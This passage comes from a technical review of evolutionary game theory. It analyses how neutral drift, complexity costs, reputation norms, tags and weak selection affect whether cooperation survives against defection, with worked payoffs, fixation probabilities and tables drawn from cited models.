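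Neutral drift remains possible among these strategies. For example, one automaton defects in round 1, then cooperates, and returns to its first state if the partner defects while it is cooperating. A mutant with the same number of states can ignore such defections. The two strategies have equal costs and play identically against each other, so they are exactly neutral. But once the mutant is common, ALLD can invade, because ALLD earns 2.7 against the mutant and the mutant earns only 1.8 against itself.

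ALLD is much harder for a single type of mutant to invade. However small k is, the mutant needs a share of at least about 5.6%, which is also the share TFT needs to grow. But suspicious TFT behaves like ALLD among defectors, and its payoff is only k lower because of its extra state. As k approaches zero, it can spread by chance almost as easily as a neutral mutant, and cooperators can then invade.

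For this reason, defection did not take over in van Veelen and García's simulations as soon as complexity had a cost. The simulations used costs of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 per state. As the cost fell, the average level of cooperation rose and approached the level in populations without complexity costs.

### When a difference is small enough to ignore

The fixation formula shows when a difference in payoff is too small to have much effect. If a mutant always earns s more than the residents, every ratio γ in the formula equals exp(−βs), and the mutant's chance of taking over is

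φ = (1 − exp(−βs)) / (1 − exp(−Nβs)).

A disadvantage makes s negative. If the magnitude of βs is well below 1/N, φ is close to 1/N and the mutant is almost neutral. If the magnitude is well above 1/N, selection largely determines the result.

A complexity cost k puts TFT at a disadvantage of k against ALLC, and suspicious TFT at the same disadvantage against ALLD. Both effects work against cooperation.

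| N | k | Nβk | ALLC takes over TFT | Suspicious TFT takes over ALLD | Neutral chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1.05% | 0.95% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.57% | 0.58% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 9.5% | 0.0005% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.16% | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.10% | 0.000005% | 0.01% |

*Fixation probabilities with a cost of k per state, for β = 1 and no mistakes.*

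At k = 0.001, the cost has little effect in a population of 100. In a population of 10,000, the same cost makes ALLC ten times as likely as a neutral mutant to take over TFT, and leaves suspicious TFT almost no chance of taking over ALLD. Stronger selection has the same effect as a larger population. This agrees with van Veelen and García's finding that larger populations favour defection when the cost of complexity is fixed.

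By the same rule, contrite tit-for-tat's protection against ALLC depends on population size. With a 1% mistake rate, its advantage is about 0.009. In a population of 100, this is slightly less than 1/N, so ALLC still takes over with a probability of 0.6%, not far below the neutral 1%. In a population of 1,000, the probability falls to less than two in a million.

A small complexity cost could remove that protection. Contrite tit-for-tat needs three states if players track their own mistakes as well as their partner's moves, while ALLC needs one. A cost above about 0.004 per state would outweigh the advantage of 0.009, and selection would favour ALLC. Win-stay, lose-shift has a much larger margin, because it earns 0.351 more than a rare ALLC player and needs only one extra state.

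## When cooperation depends on reputation

So far, players have responded only to what a partner did to them. People also help strangers who have helped others, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. It relies on discriminators, players who help recipients with a good reputation and refuse the rest. A discriminator doesn't have to meet the same partner twice, but does have to know how others have behaved.

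When everyone has a good reputation, a discriminator helps everyone, as ALLC does. Drift can therefore replace discriminators with ALLC, just as it can replace TFT. But the arrival of defectors has a different effect here, because a discriminator who refuses to help a defector may lose its own good reputation.

### Drift between discriminators and unconditional cooperators

Nowak and Sigmund (1998) gave the original analysis in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. In each round of their model, every player is a donor once and a recipient once, with random partners. Helping lowers the donor's payoff by c, raises the recipient's by b and gives the donor a good reputation. Refusing gives the donor a bad reputation, whoever the recipient is. Discriminators help everyone in the first round and only recipients with a good reputation after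 that.

Without defectors, everyone helps in every round, so discriminators and ALLC are neutral at any mixture. Now let y be the share of discriminators and z the share of defectors. Over a game of two rounds, the payoffs differ as follows:

ALLD − ALLC = 2c − by

discriminator − ALLC = cz

Nowak and Sigmund point out that these equations are the same as those for TFT, ALLC and ALLD in a repeated game with a continuation probability of one half. With b = 3 and c = 1, defectors fail at once if discriminators make up more than two thirds of the population, and take over if they make up less than half. Between these thresholds, defectors spread and then disappear. For example, defectors that invade a mixture with 55% discriminators reach about 14% of the population before dying out, leaving 85% discriminators.

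Longer games remove most of this middle zone.

| Rounds | Defectors fail at once if discriminators are above | Cooperation collapses if discriminators are below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 36.6% |
| 5 | 41.7% | 33.6% |
| 10 | 37.0% | 33.3% |
| Random, 10 on average | 37.0% | 37.0% |

*Thresholds for b = 3 and c = 1, from Nowak and Sigmund's formulas.*

In the repeated game with ten rounds on average, the middle zone ran from 5.6% to 37%. It is so much narrower here because a discriminator that refuses to help a defector loses its good reputation, and other discriminators then refuse to help it. In a two-round game, the refusal comes in the last round and has no consequences, but in a longer game it can start a chain of refusals among discriminators.

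When the number of rounds is random, the zone disappears, and failed invasions no longer restore the population's resistance. The payoffs imply that failed invasions slightly weaken it instead. With 60% discriminators and 1% defectors, ALLC players earn about 0.012 more per round than discriminators because they never lose their good reputation. By the time the defectors have died out, the ratio of discriminators to ALLC players has fallen by about 2%. The finding that defectors can succeed only if they invade rarely therefore depends on a fixed and fairly small number of rounds.

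Nowak and Sigmund also simulated populations of 100 players with a finer scale of reputations and occasional mutation. Discriminators replaced defectors, then more lenient players spread among the discriminators by drift, and defectors returned. When the simulations left out unconditional cooperators, cooperation lasted much longer. This matches what Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak found for repeated games.

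### Incomplete knowledge and distrust of strangers

Discriminators often have to act without knowing a recipient's reputation. Suppose they know it with probability q and otherwise assume that it is good. If each player is a donor or a recipient with equal probability in each round, and the game continues with probability w, defectors spread when the share of discriminators is below

c(2 − w) / (bwq).

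For b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, this threshold is 41% if discriminators know everyone's reputation and 81% if they know only half of the reputations. In a population of 100 discriminators, the chance that a single ALLC mutant spreads far enough for defectors to invade is 1.7% in the first case and 5.3% in the second. Even in very long games, discriminators cannot resist defectors at all unless q exceeds c/b.

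In the game of two rounds, distrusting strangers ends the neutrality between discriminators and ALLC but does not make cooperation safe. The neutrality ends because discriminators who refuse some recipients in the first round damage their own reputations. Selection then moves a population without defectors to a mixture with a share c/(b − c) of discriminators, which is 50% in the example. Defectors earn more in that mixture than either cooperative strategy.

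Once discriminators make up more than c/b of the population, selection also removes their distrust of strangers, because those who trust more earn more. Nowak and Sigmund conclude that trust should rise until discriminators help every stranger, which makes them neutral towards ALLC again. Other assumptions about what players know about one another can lead to a stable mixture instead. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* cites work by Brandt and Sigmund in which players learn more about one another over time, and trusting discriminators coexist stably with unconditional cooperators.

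### What a good reputation is worth

A community can avoid the chain of refusals if refusing a recipient with a bad reputation does not harm the donor's reputation. The norms called simple standing and stern judging both work this way. Under stern judging, a donor also gets a bad reputation for helping such a recipient.

Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, give a general test for norms of this kind. They assume a very large population in which everyone agrees on each player's reputation and each assessment is wrong with probability μ. The test compares the payoff a player gives up by helping with the long-term value of a good reputation.

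That value is easy to find when all donors are discriminators and judgements don't depend on the donor's previous reputation. A reputation then lasts until its owner next acts as a donor. Since each player is equally likely to be a donor or a recipient in any round, a player is a recipient once, on average, before then. Discriminators help a recipient only if their reputation is good, so a good reputation is worth exactly b more than a bad one.

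Let R(help) and R(refuse) be the probabilities that the norm assigns a good reputation after each action. Errors shrink the difference between them by a factor of 1 − 2μ. Helping is therefore the better choice if

(1 − 2μ)[R(help) − R(refuse)]b > c,

and refusing is better if the inequality is reversed. A norm is evolutionarily stable if the action it prescribes is strictly better in every situation.

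Simple standing and stern judging both pass this test for b = 3 and c = 1 even when errors are common. Glynatsi and colleagues consider wrong assessments, failed attempts to help, and defections that look like cooperation. If each of these errors occurs 10% of the time, b/c only has to exceed about 1.54.

Errors also end the neutrality between discriminators and ALLC, since some players always have a bad reputation by mistake. With assessment errors of 1%, ALLC earns 0.01 less than discriminators under simple standing, because it pays to help these players and gains nothing by it. Under stern judging it also damages its own reputation, and a rare ALLC player earns 0.039 less. (Both figures are for one turn as donor and one as recipient.)

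As with contrite tit-for-tat, an advantage of about 0.01 does little to stop drift in a small population. The stability result also assumes that the whole population shares one way of judging, which no individual can change. It therefore rules out drift in how players act but does not cover drift in how they judge.

### Equalizer norms

If helping and refusing are equally good in every situation, the norm is an equalizer. A mutant then earns the same as the residents whatever it does. For discriminators in the simple case above, the inequality becomes an equation:

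R(help) − R(refuse) = c / ((1 − 2μ)b).

With b = 3, c = 1 and no errors, the difference must be one third. A norm can achieve this by always giving a good reputation to those who help, and giving one with probability two thirds to those who refuse. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, call this kind of norm generous scoring and describe it as the counterpart of generous tit-for-tat (GTFT). With these payoffs, GTFT is also an equalizer when it forgives two thirds of defections.

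Under generous scoring, residents always have a good reputation, so they receive 3 and give up 1, for a net payoff of 2. The same is true of a rare ALLC player. A rare defector has a good reputation two thirds of the time, so it receives 2 on average and gives up nothing, which also leaves it with a net payoff of 2.

Nobody can gain by switching strategies, so the norm is a Nash equilibrium. *The Evolution of a Unified Framework of Reciprocity* adds that this holds however sophisticated the alternative strategy is. But evolutionary stability requires mutants to do strictly worse. Here none do, so any mutant, including a defector, can spread by drift.

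The payoffs are equal only while mutants are rare. If ALLC drifts to 10% of the population, a rare defector always receives help from ALLC players and receives it from discriminators two thirds of the time. It earns 0.3 + 1.8 = 2.1, while the cooperators earn 2. As defectors become more common, they also gain an advantage over discriminators, because a good reputation is worth less when fewer donors reward it.

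Under a stricter norm, ALLC can drift to a larger share of the population before defectors can gain. If those who refuse to help get a good reputation only half the time, a rare defector earns 1.5 among discriminators, and defectors can gain once ALLC exceeds one third of the population. If refusing always leads to a bad reputation, the threshold is two thirds.

Equalizers do not guarantee much cooperation either. Glynatsi and colleagues describe an equalizer called cautious scoring. It gives a bad reputation to anyone who refuses to help a recipient with a bad reputation, and gives those who help a good reputation only one third of the time. With assessment errors of 1%, residents using cautious scoring cooperate half the time and earn 1, compared with 1.97 under generous scoring. In both cases, mutants earn exactly the same as residents.

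### Reciprocators that coexist with defectors

In another group of models, defectors never disappear, so ALLC cannot drift. Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence in N-player giving games*, study integrated reciprocators, who help everyone if they received help in the previous round and otherwise help only those with a good reputation.

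The assessment rule gives a good reputation only to players who behave like integrated reciprocators. While defectors are present, ALLC players also have a bad reputation, because they help defectors.

In games between pairs, let r be the share of integrated reciprocators, with defectors making up the rest. The payoffs are:

- Integrated reciprocator: br − c[r + (1 − r)r]. It receives help from every other reciprocator. It helps everyone if it has just received help, which has probability r, and otherwise only other reciprocators.
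- ALLD: br². It receives help only from reciprocators who have just received help themselves.
- A rare ALLC player: br² − c. It receives the same help as a defector but always pays c.

Integrated reciprocators earn more than defectors when (1 − r)(b − c) > c, where r is the reciprocators' share of the population. When they are rare, they seldom receive help, so they mostly help one another. As they become common, they nearly always receive help and therefore help defectors as well. With b = 3 and c = 1, a single defector among them would earn 3 while they earned 2. The population settles at r = (b − 2c)/(b − c), provided that b > 2c.

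In a group of n players, the equilibrium share is 1 − [c/(b − c)]^(1/(n − 1)).

| Group size | Reciprocators at b/c = 3 | Reciprocators at b/c = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 29% | 50% |
| 5 | 16% | 29% |
| 10 | 7% | 14% |

*The remaining players are defectors.*

Defectors are therefore a minority only in small groups or when the benefit is large. In pairs, b must exceed 3c, and in groups of five it must exceed 17c.

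ALLC cannot spread in this mixture because it always earns c less than ALLD. In pairs with b = 3 and c = 1, reciprocators and defectors both earn 0.75, while a rare ALLC player earns −0.25. Sasaki and colleagues prove that any population containing all three strategies eventually loses ALLC and settles at the mixture of the other two.

### Adding punishment

Sasaki and Uchida (2025), in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, add punishment to the model for pairs. A reciprocator who did not receive help in the previous round now pays γ to impose a penalty β on a partner with a bad reputation. Its payoff minus a defector's is

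−(b − c + β + γ)r² + (b − 2c + β + 2γ)r − γ.

With b = 3, c = 1, β = 1.5 and γ = 0.5, this is positive when r is between 18% and 70%. Below 18%, reciprocators disappear because there are too many defectors to punish. Above 18%, the population settles at 70% reciprocators and 30% defectors. The added cooperation raises the average payoff from 0.75 to 1.13, even after subtracting the losses from punishment.

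Without defectors, integrated reciprocators and ALLC would be neutral in this model. But a defector entering any mixture of the two earns c more than they do, so defectors multiply. As long as enough reciprocators remain, the population then reaches the stable mixture and ALLC dies out.

For comparison, Sasaki and Uchida examine strong reciprocators, who help players with a good reputation and punish the rest, but do not help others merely because they have received help. With the same numbers, strong reciprocators eliminate defectors once they exceed 12.5% of the population. Selection then favours neither strong reciprocators nor ALLC, so drift can eventually replace nearly all the strong reciprocators with ALLC, after which defectors take over.

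That drift must go far before it undermines cooperation, however, because once even a few defectors arrive, ALLC players get a bad reputation and risk punishment. In an even mixture of ALLC and strong reciprocators, this lowers ALLC's payoff from 2 to −0.25, while strong reciprocators earn 2.25. Bendor and Swistak's conformity strategy has a similar effect.

Strong reciprocators can recover even after falling to 10% of the population. If another 1% defects and the remaining 89% plays ALLC, strong reciprocators earn 2.42, defectors 2.52 and ALLC players only 1.52. Strong reciprocators and defectors both spread at the expense of ALLC. Strong reciprocators soon pass 12.5%, then start to earn more than the defectors and eliminate them. When defectors appear often, strong reciprocity is therefore much safer than its eventual collapse suggests.

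### Complexity costs

Keeping track of reputations may require effort. If this effort lowers the payoff of conditional strategies by d, strong reciprocators are no longer neutral relative to ALLC. Once the defectors are gone, ALLC earns d more than strong reciprocators, so selection replaces them with ALLC, which leaves the population open to defection.

Integrated reciprocators can survive the same cost, because the defectors around them keep ALLC out. In pairs with b = 3 and c = 1, the mixture persists until d reaches 0.125 without punishment and 0.27 with it. The cost does lower the share of reciprocators, for example from 50% to 36% at d = 0.1 without punishment.

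Sasaki and colleagues argue that a small cost of thinking, d, even makes the mixture more stable. A mutant with another conditional rule has a bad reputation, so it can earn at most as much as a defector. Without this cost, a mutant that never helps anyone in practice is neutral relative to ALLD and can spread by drift. With the cost, it earns d less than ALLD, so it is no longer neutral.

But the cost also makes universal defection stable. With neither the cost nor punishment, a few integrated reciprocators can invade a population of defectors. At d = 0.1, they can invade only if they exceed 14% of the population, or 23% if they also punish. So the cost blocks harmful drift within the mixture but makes cooperation harder to recover if it is lost.

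These results depend heavily on the assessment rule, which identifies integrated reciprocators without error and gives every other strategy a bad reputation, including ALLC whenever defectors are present. If players disagreed about reputations, or judged ALLC by its generosity, ALLC might spread after all. Both Sasaki and colleagues and Sasaki and Uchida leave private and mistaken judgements to later work.

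### Whether neutrality itself protects cooperation

In these models, neutrality at most delays the loss of cooperation. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, drift takes time to replace discriminators, and defectors that arrive in the meantime may restore them if games are short. But in the simulations, cooperation lasted longer without the neutral alternative. Equalizer norms make every mutant neutral while it is rare, so even defectors can drift in, and these norms offer the least resistance.

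The norms that Glynatsi and colleagues identify as stable end the neutrality between ALLC and discriminating, because errors make ALLC slightly worse. Residents lose little from these errors, still earning 1.98 out of a possible 2 when 1% of assessments are wrong. Integrated reciprocators rely on a much larger disadvantage for ALLC, which lasts only while defectors remain in the population. With defectors present, the average payoff in the examples for pairs is only 0.75 without punishment and 1.13 with it.

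## Neutral groups, changing tags and weak selection

Researchers have also credited neutrality with protecting cooperation in models without reciprocity. Players in these models do not respond to what others have done, so drift between tit-for-tat (TFT) and ALLC plays no part. "Neutral" means something different in each model. It can describe contact between separate groups, the position of a lone cooperator among defectors, or a contest between cooperators and defectors in which payoffs hardly matter.

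### Groups that earn nothing from one another

*Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in neutral populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2017) places several groups, called "populations" in the paper, on one square grid. Each player has four neighbours and starts in a random group. Each group starts with as many cooperators as defectors.

Neighbours from the same group play a simplified prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earns T, the temptation to defect, which is greater than 1. All other payoffs are zero. Neighbours from different groups earn nothing from each other.

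The groups still compete for space. At each step, a random player compares its total payoff with that of a random neighbour and uses the pairwise imitation rule with β = 10 to decide whether to copy the neighbour. A player who copies a neighbour takes on both the neighbour's behaviour and its group.

With a single group, cooperators survive by forming clusters in which they mostly meet one another, but only up to T = 1.037. A second group raises this limit to 2.85. The share of cooperators increases with the number of groups.

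The reason is that defectors can exploit only their own group. Suppose T = 1.2 and a defector has cooperators on all four sides. If they belong to its group, the defector earns 4.8 while each cooperator earns 3, so the cooperators tend to copy it. If they belong to another group, the defector earns nothing and will almost certainly copy one of them.

A defector can resist foreign cooperators only while it has cooperators from its own group to exploit. With three such neighbours it earns 3.6, more than the 3 that a foreign cooperator on the edge of a cluster typically earns, but with two it earns only 2.4. As defection spreads within a group, it therefore removes the cooperators that defectors need to resist other groups.

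With two groups, this produces a cycle. Defectors of group 1 displace cooperators of group 1, and cooperators of group 2 then displace those defectors. Defectors of group 2 displace the cooperators of group 2, and cooperators of group 1 then displace those defectors. With a third group, each cooperator can displace two kinds of defector instead of one, but still only defectors of its own group can displace it.

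The groups are neutral only in that they earn nothing from each other. Most pairings here are not neutral games, because their payoffs differ.

| Pairing | First type meets its own | The two types meet | Second type meets its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators of groups 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperators of group 1, defectors of group 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Defectors of groups 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

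*Payoffs in Szolnoki and Perc's model. When the two types meet, both earn the amount shown.*

Only the defectors of different groups are strictly neutral. Cooperators do better where their own group is more common. A lone cooperator surrounded by cooperators of another group earns nothing, while each of those neighbors earns 3. This is why borders between two groups of cooperators straighten and small islands shrink, as Szolnoki and Perc observe. Under pure drift, the borders would wander and become ragged.

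So the results of this model come mostly from selection, which can have this effect only because players have fixed neighbours. If everyone met everyone else, a cooperator of group 1 would earn x, the share of such cooperators in the whole population, and a defector of the same group would earn Tx. Cooperators would then lose to the defectors of their own group whenever T exceeded 1, however many groups there were. On the grid, a cluster of cooperators can replace defectors of other groups where no defectors of its own group are nearby.

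Raising the temptation to defect, T, in one group does not necessarily harm cooperation. With T fixed at 1.05 in group 1, raising it in group 2 reduces group 2's cooperators but increases group 1's, because the defectors that group 1's cooperators displace become more common. Cooperators survived even when T was 100 in group 2. They disappear only when T rises in both groups together and exceeds 2.85. Szolnoki and Perc explain this by comparing it to similar cycles of four types, which break down once some invasions become much faster than others.

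With three groups and temptations of 1.05, 1.05 and 1.8, the defectors with the highest temptation die out first. They advance quickly and leave behind broad stripes of defectors, which the other groups' cooperators easily take over. The cooperators they exploited often die out too. But if a few survive in an isolated patch, no remaining defector can exploit them, and they eventually fill the grid.

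The protection can last indefinitely on a large grid, since nothing in the cycle weakens it. Szolnoki and Perc simulated grids of up to 6,600 players on a side for up to a million revisions per player. On a small grid, chance could eliminate one type and break the cycle.

The model also leaves out mutation, and copying a neighbour always transfers both behaviour and group. A group that has lost its defectors therefore cannot regain them, even from defectors in other groups. A grid full of cooperators from the greediest group is safe only for this reason, since a defector from that group would earn 7.2 among neighbours earning 3.

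### Escaping defectors by changing tags

In *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, Traulsen and Nowak (2007) do allow defectors to infiltrate a group. Each player has a tag, an arbitrary visible mark such as a colour or a style of dress. The idea goes back to William Hamilton's thought experiment about a gene that gives its bearers both a green beard and a tendency to help others with green beards. The obvious weakness is that someone could have the beard without helping anyone.

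There are K tags, and each tag has both cooperators and defectors. Cooperators give up c to provide b to anyone with the same tag, and players with different tags earn nothing from each other. Any two players are equally likely to meet, and the population evolves by pairwise imitation with occasional mutation.

Suppose that everyone has a red tag and cooperates. A red defector appears, exploits the others and soon takes over. Everyone now earns nothing. A mutant with a blue tag that cooperates only with other blue players also earns nothing, because nobody shares its tag, so it is neutral and can spread only by drift. Once there are two blue cooperators, they help each other and earn more than the red defectors. Selection then helps them take over, until a blue defector appears.

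In one of Traulsen and Nowak's simulations with 50 players, blue cooperators established themselves after about 90 revisions per player. Blue defectors invaded about 30 revisions later.

Drift is therefore needed mainly at the start. For N = 100, b = 3, c = 1 and β = 1, a lone cooperator with a new tag takes over a population of defectors with probability of about 10%, ten times the neutral value. Its descendants have an advantage as soon as there are two of them, though a tiny one at first. Once they have taken over, a defector that copies their tag replaces them with a probability of 64%.

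Whether cooperators are more common on average depends on how often each of these steps happens. If all mutations between types are equally likely, a new mutant is K − 1 times as likely to have a different tag as to have the same tag and the opposite behaviour. Traulsen and Nowak therefore add up the payoffs from K − 1 contests between cooperators and defectors with different tags and one contest between those with the same tag:

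| | against cooperators | against defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | K(b − c) | −c |
| Defector | b | 0 |

Cooperators have the advantage if their row has the larger sum, that is, if K(b − c) − c > b. This gives

b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1).

The benefit (b) must exceed three times the cost (c) with two tags, twice the cost with three tags, and 1.2 times the cost with eleven tags. As the number of tags grows, the condition approaches b > c, the minimum for cooperation to be worthwhile.

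The formula assumes that mutations are rare, the population is large and selection is weak, with β well below 1/N. Stronger selection changes the result considerably.

| Tags | Required b/c under weak selection | Time cooperating, β = 0.001 | Time cooperating, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 50% | 14% |
| 3 | 2 | 51% | 24% |
| 8 | 1.29 | 52% | 53% |
| 20 | 1.11 | 52% | 75% |

*Shares of time for N = 100, b = 3 and c = 1 when mutation is very rare.*

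Under weak selection, meeting the condition raises cooperation only slightly above half. When β = 1, cooperation can rise much higher, but reaching half takes eight tags, or about 20 in a population of 1,000. Selection strongly favours a defector who copies the current tag from the start, whereas the first few cooperators with a new tag still depend largely on luck.

The condition for cooperation also depends on how tags and behaviour mutate. Under weak selection it becomes b/c > 1 + 2u/v, where u is the rate of mutations that change only behaviour and v is the rate of those that change both behaviour and tag. A new form of cooperation has to start with a mutation that changes both, and such mutations are very rare if tag and behaviour depend on separate genes. For example, suppose that ten genetic units determine the tag, one determines behaviour, and each mutates with a probability of one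 in a thousand. The benefit would then have to be about 200 times the cost.

Traulsen and Nowak find that tags are more useful if one gene affects both tag and behaviour, or if people learn the two together. A person who sees that others are exploiting red cooperators might stop cooperating under the red tag and cooperate again with trusted partners under a blue one. The model depends on the assumption that this happens as often as any other change, but there is no evidence for it in the model.

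Frequent mutation hinders cooperation here, whereas in a population of reciprocators it can limit the spread of ALLC. When mutation constantly supplies defectors with every tag, a new group of cooperators cannot escape them by having a different tag. Cooperation can still evolve, but the benefit it requires therefore rises with the mutation rate.

In this model, neutrality helps cooperation return after defectors have won, much as drift towards suspicious TFT helps reciprocators escape from defection. But neutrality does not protect cooperators who share a tag. They prosper only until a defector copies it, so cooperation can be common on average without being stable under any one tag.

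Spatial structure can make tags more durable. *Evolutionary game dynamics in phenotype space* (2008) reports a general finding that tag-based cooperation is difficult to obtain when everyone meets everyone else. In a spatial model by Vincent Jansen and Minus van Baalen, separate genes determine tag and behaviour. *Evolution of joint cooperation under phenotypic variations* reports that a tight link between these genes keeps tags few and altruism low, while a somewhat looser link lets many tags coexist and raises altruism to high levels.

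More tags can instead favour players who cooperate unconditionally over those who help only players with their own tag. *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* (Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han, 2025) simulates a snowdrift game on a grid with uninhabitable sites. When the cost of cooperation was low and these sites were not too clustered, more tags suppressed cooperation limited to players with the same tag and increased unconditional cooperation.

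### When selection is too weak to matter

Cooperators can also persist without groups or tags if the population is small and defectors have only a slight advantage. In *The edge of neutral evolution in social dilemmas*, Cremer, Reichenbach and Frey (2009) study unconditional cooperators and defectors in a Moran process. Every player has a fitness of 1 plus its payoff, so a defector's fitness is always c higher than a cooperator's. The population starts with equal numbers of each type, and one type eventually disappears because there is no mutation.

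Cremer and colleagues measure how long both types last, because this shows whether drift or selection dominates. Under pure drift, the average time is proportional to the population size N, at about 0.69N generations, where a generation is N births and deaths. If selection steadily removes the cooperators, the time grows only with the logarithm of N. If selection favours whichever type is rarer, the time grows exponentially with N, so both types can persist for an extremely long time.

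The next table shows the change from drift to selection when defectors have an advantage of 0.01.

| N | Average time under pure drift | Average time with c = 0.01 | Chance that cooperators take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 | 68 | 38% |
| 250 | 173 | 156 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 693 | 317 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 6,931 | 521 | practically 0 |
| 100,000 | 69,315 | 749 | practically 0 |

*Generations until one type disappears, starting from equal numbers, calculated with Cremer and colleagues' method.*

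In a population of 100, the defectors' advantage makes almost no difference to the time. Above 1,000, each tenfold increase in population size adds only about 200 generations. Cremer and colleagues place the boundary between the two regimes at

cN = 2.5,

which is a population of 250 in this example. They call it the "edge of neutral evolution". Halving the defectors' advantage doubles the population size at which selection takes over.

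The rule that determines when small payoff differences between two cooperative strategies can be ignored also applies here to defectors. If fitness is exp(βπ), the boundary is at about βcN = 2.5. In a population of 100 with c = 1, drift therefore dominates only if β is below 0.025. This report's examples usually use β = 1, which is forty times higher, so this kind of protection would be negligible in them.

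Selection never favours cooperators, even on the drift side of the boundary, where drift only makes the defectors' advantage less reliable. If cooperators and defectors start in equal numbers, the cooperators' chance of taking over is 1/(1 + exp(cN/2)), which is always below one half. It is close to one half only when cN is far below 1, and it is 22% at the boundary.

Cremer and colleagues give more weight to the extra time that cooperators survive. They argue that, in nature, the rules of the game often change before either type would have disappeared, so a delay can matter even if defectors would have won in the end. The argument is reasonable for a small population in a changing environment. But the delay cannot explain how cooperators became common in the first place, since a lone cooperator has at most a 1/N chance of taking over.

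The boundary differs in other social dilemmas. Suppose a player gains g₁ by defecting against a cooperator and g₂ by defecting against a defector. When both gains are positive, drift dominates if g₁ + g₂ is below about 5/N, which reduces to the earlier result when both equal c.

A second region occurs where g₂ is close to zero, as it is in Szolnoki and Perc's payoffs. Defecting then gives an advantage only against cooperators, so the last few cooperators face almost no selection and persist longer. The average time grows with the square root of N. Halving the small remaining difference g₂ quadruples the population size at the boundary, instead of doubling it. Defectors still win in the end, so cooperators gain only the extra time.

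Chance can favour cooperators more systematically when populations grow. Melbinger, Cremer and Frey (2010), in *Evolutionary game theory in growing populations*, simulate many small populations that grow faster if they contain more cooperators. Suppose one population starts with three cooperators and one defector, and another with one cooperator and three defectors. If the first grows to 40 players and the second to 20, cooperators rise from 50% to 58% of the total, even though their share of each population stays the same.

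Within each population, defectors still have the advantage, so the rise is temporary. The rise also requires small founding populations, because only these differ enough by chance. In Melbinger and colleagues' main example, where the selection strength is 0.05, the upper limit is about 33 founders according to their approximate formula. They suggest that a temporary rise may be enough for bacteria that repeatedly disperse and form new colonies.

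The benefit can last longer if defectors cannot survive alone. *Public goods games in populations with fluctuating size* (McAvoy, Fraiman and colleagues, 2017) describes a model in which selection favours defectors in every mixed population, but a population without cooperators dies out. If drift eliminates the defectors first, the remaining cooperators can survive.

Random changes in payoffs can have a more lasting effect than drift, whose effect shrinks as the population grows. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, study payoff fluctuations that affect everyone at once, such as those caused by changes in the supply of nutrients. These fluctuations push the population towards an even mixture of cooperators and defectors, which drift does not do. If the push is strong enough, the two types coexist stably even in a very large population.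 Under weak selection, this requires fluctuations much larger than the average payoffs.
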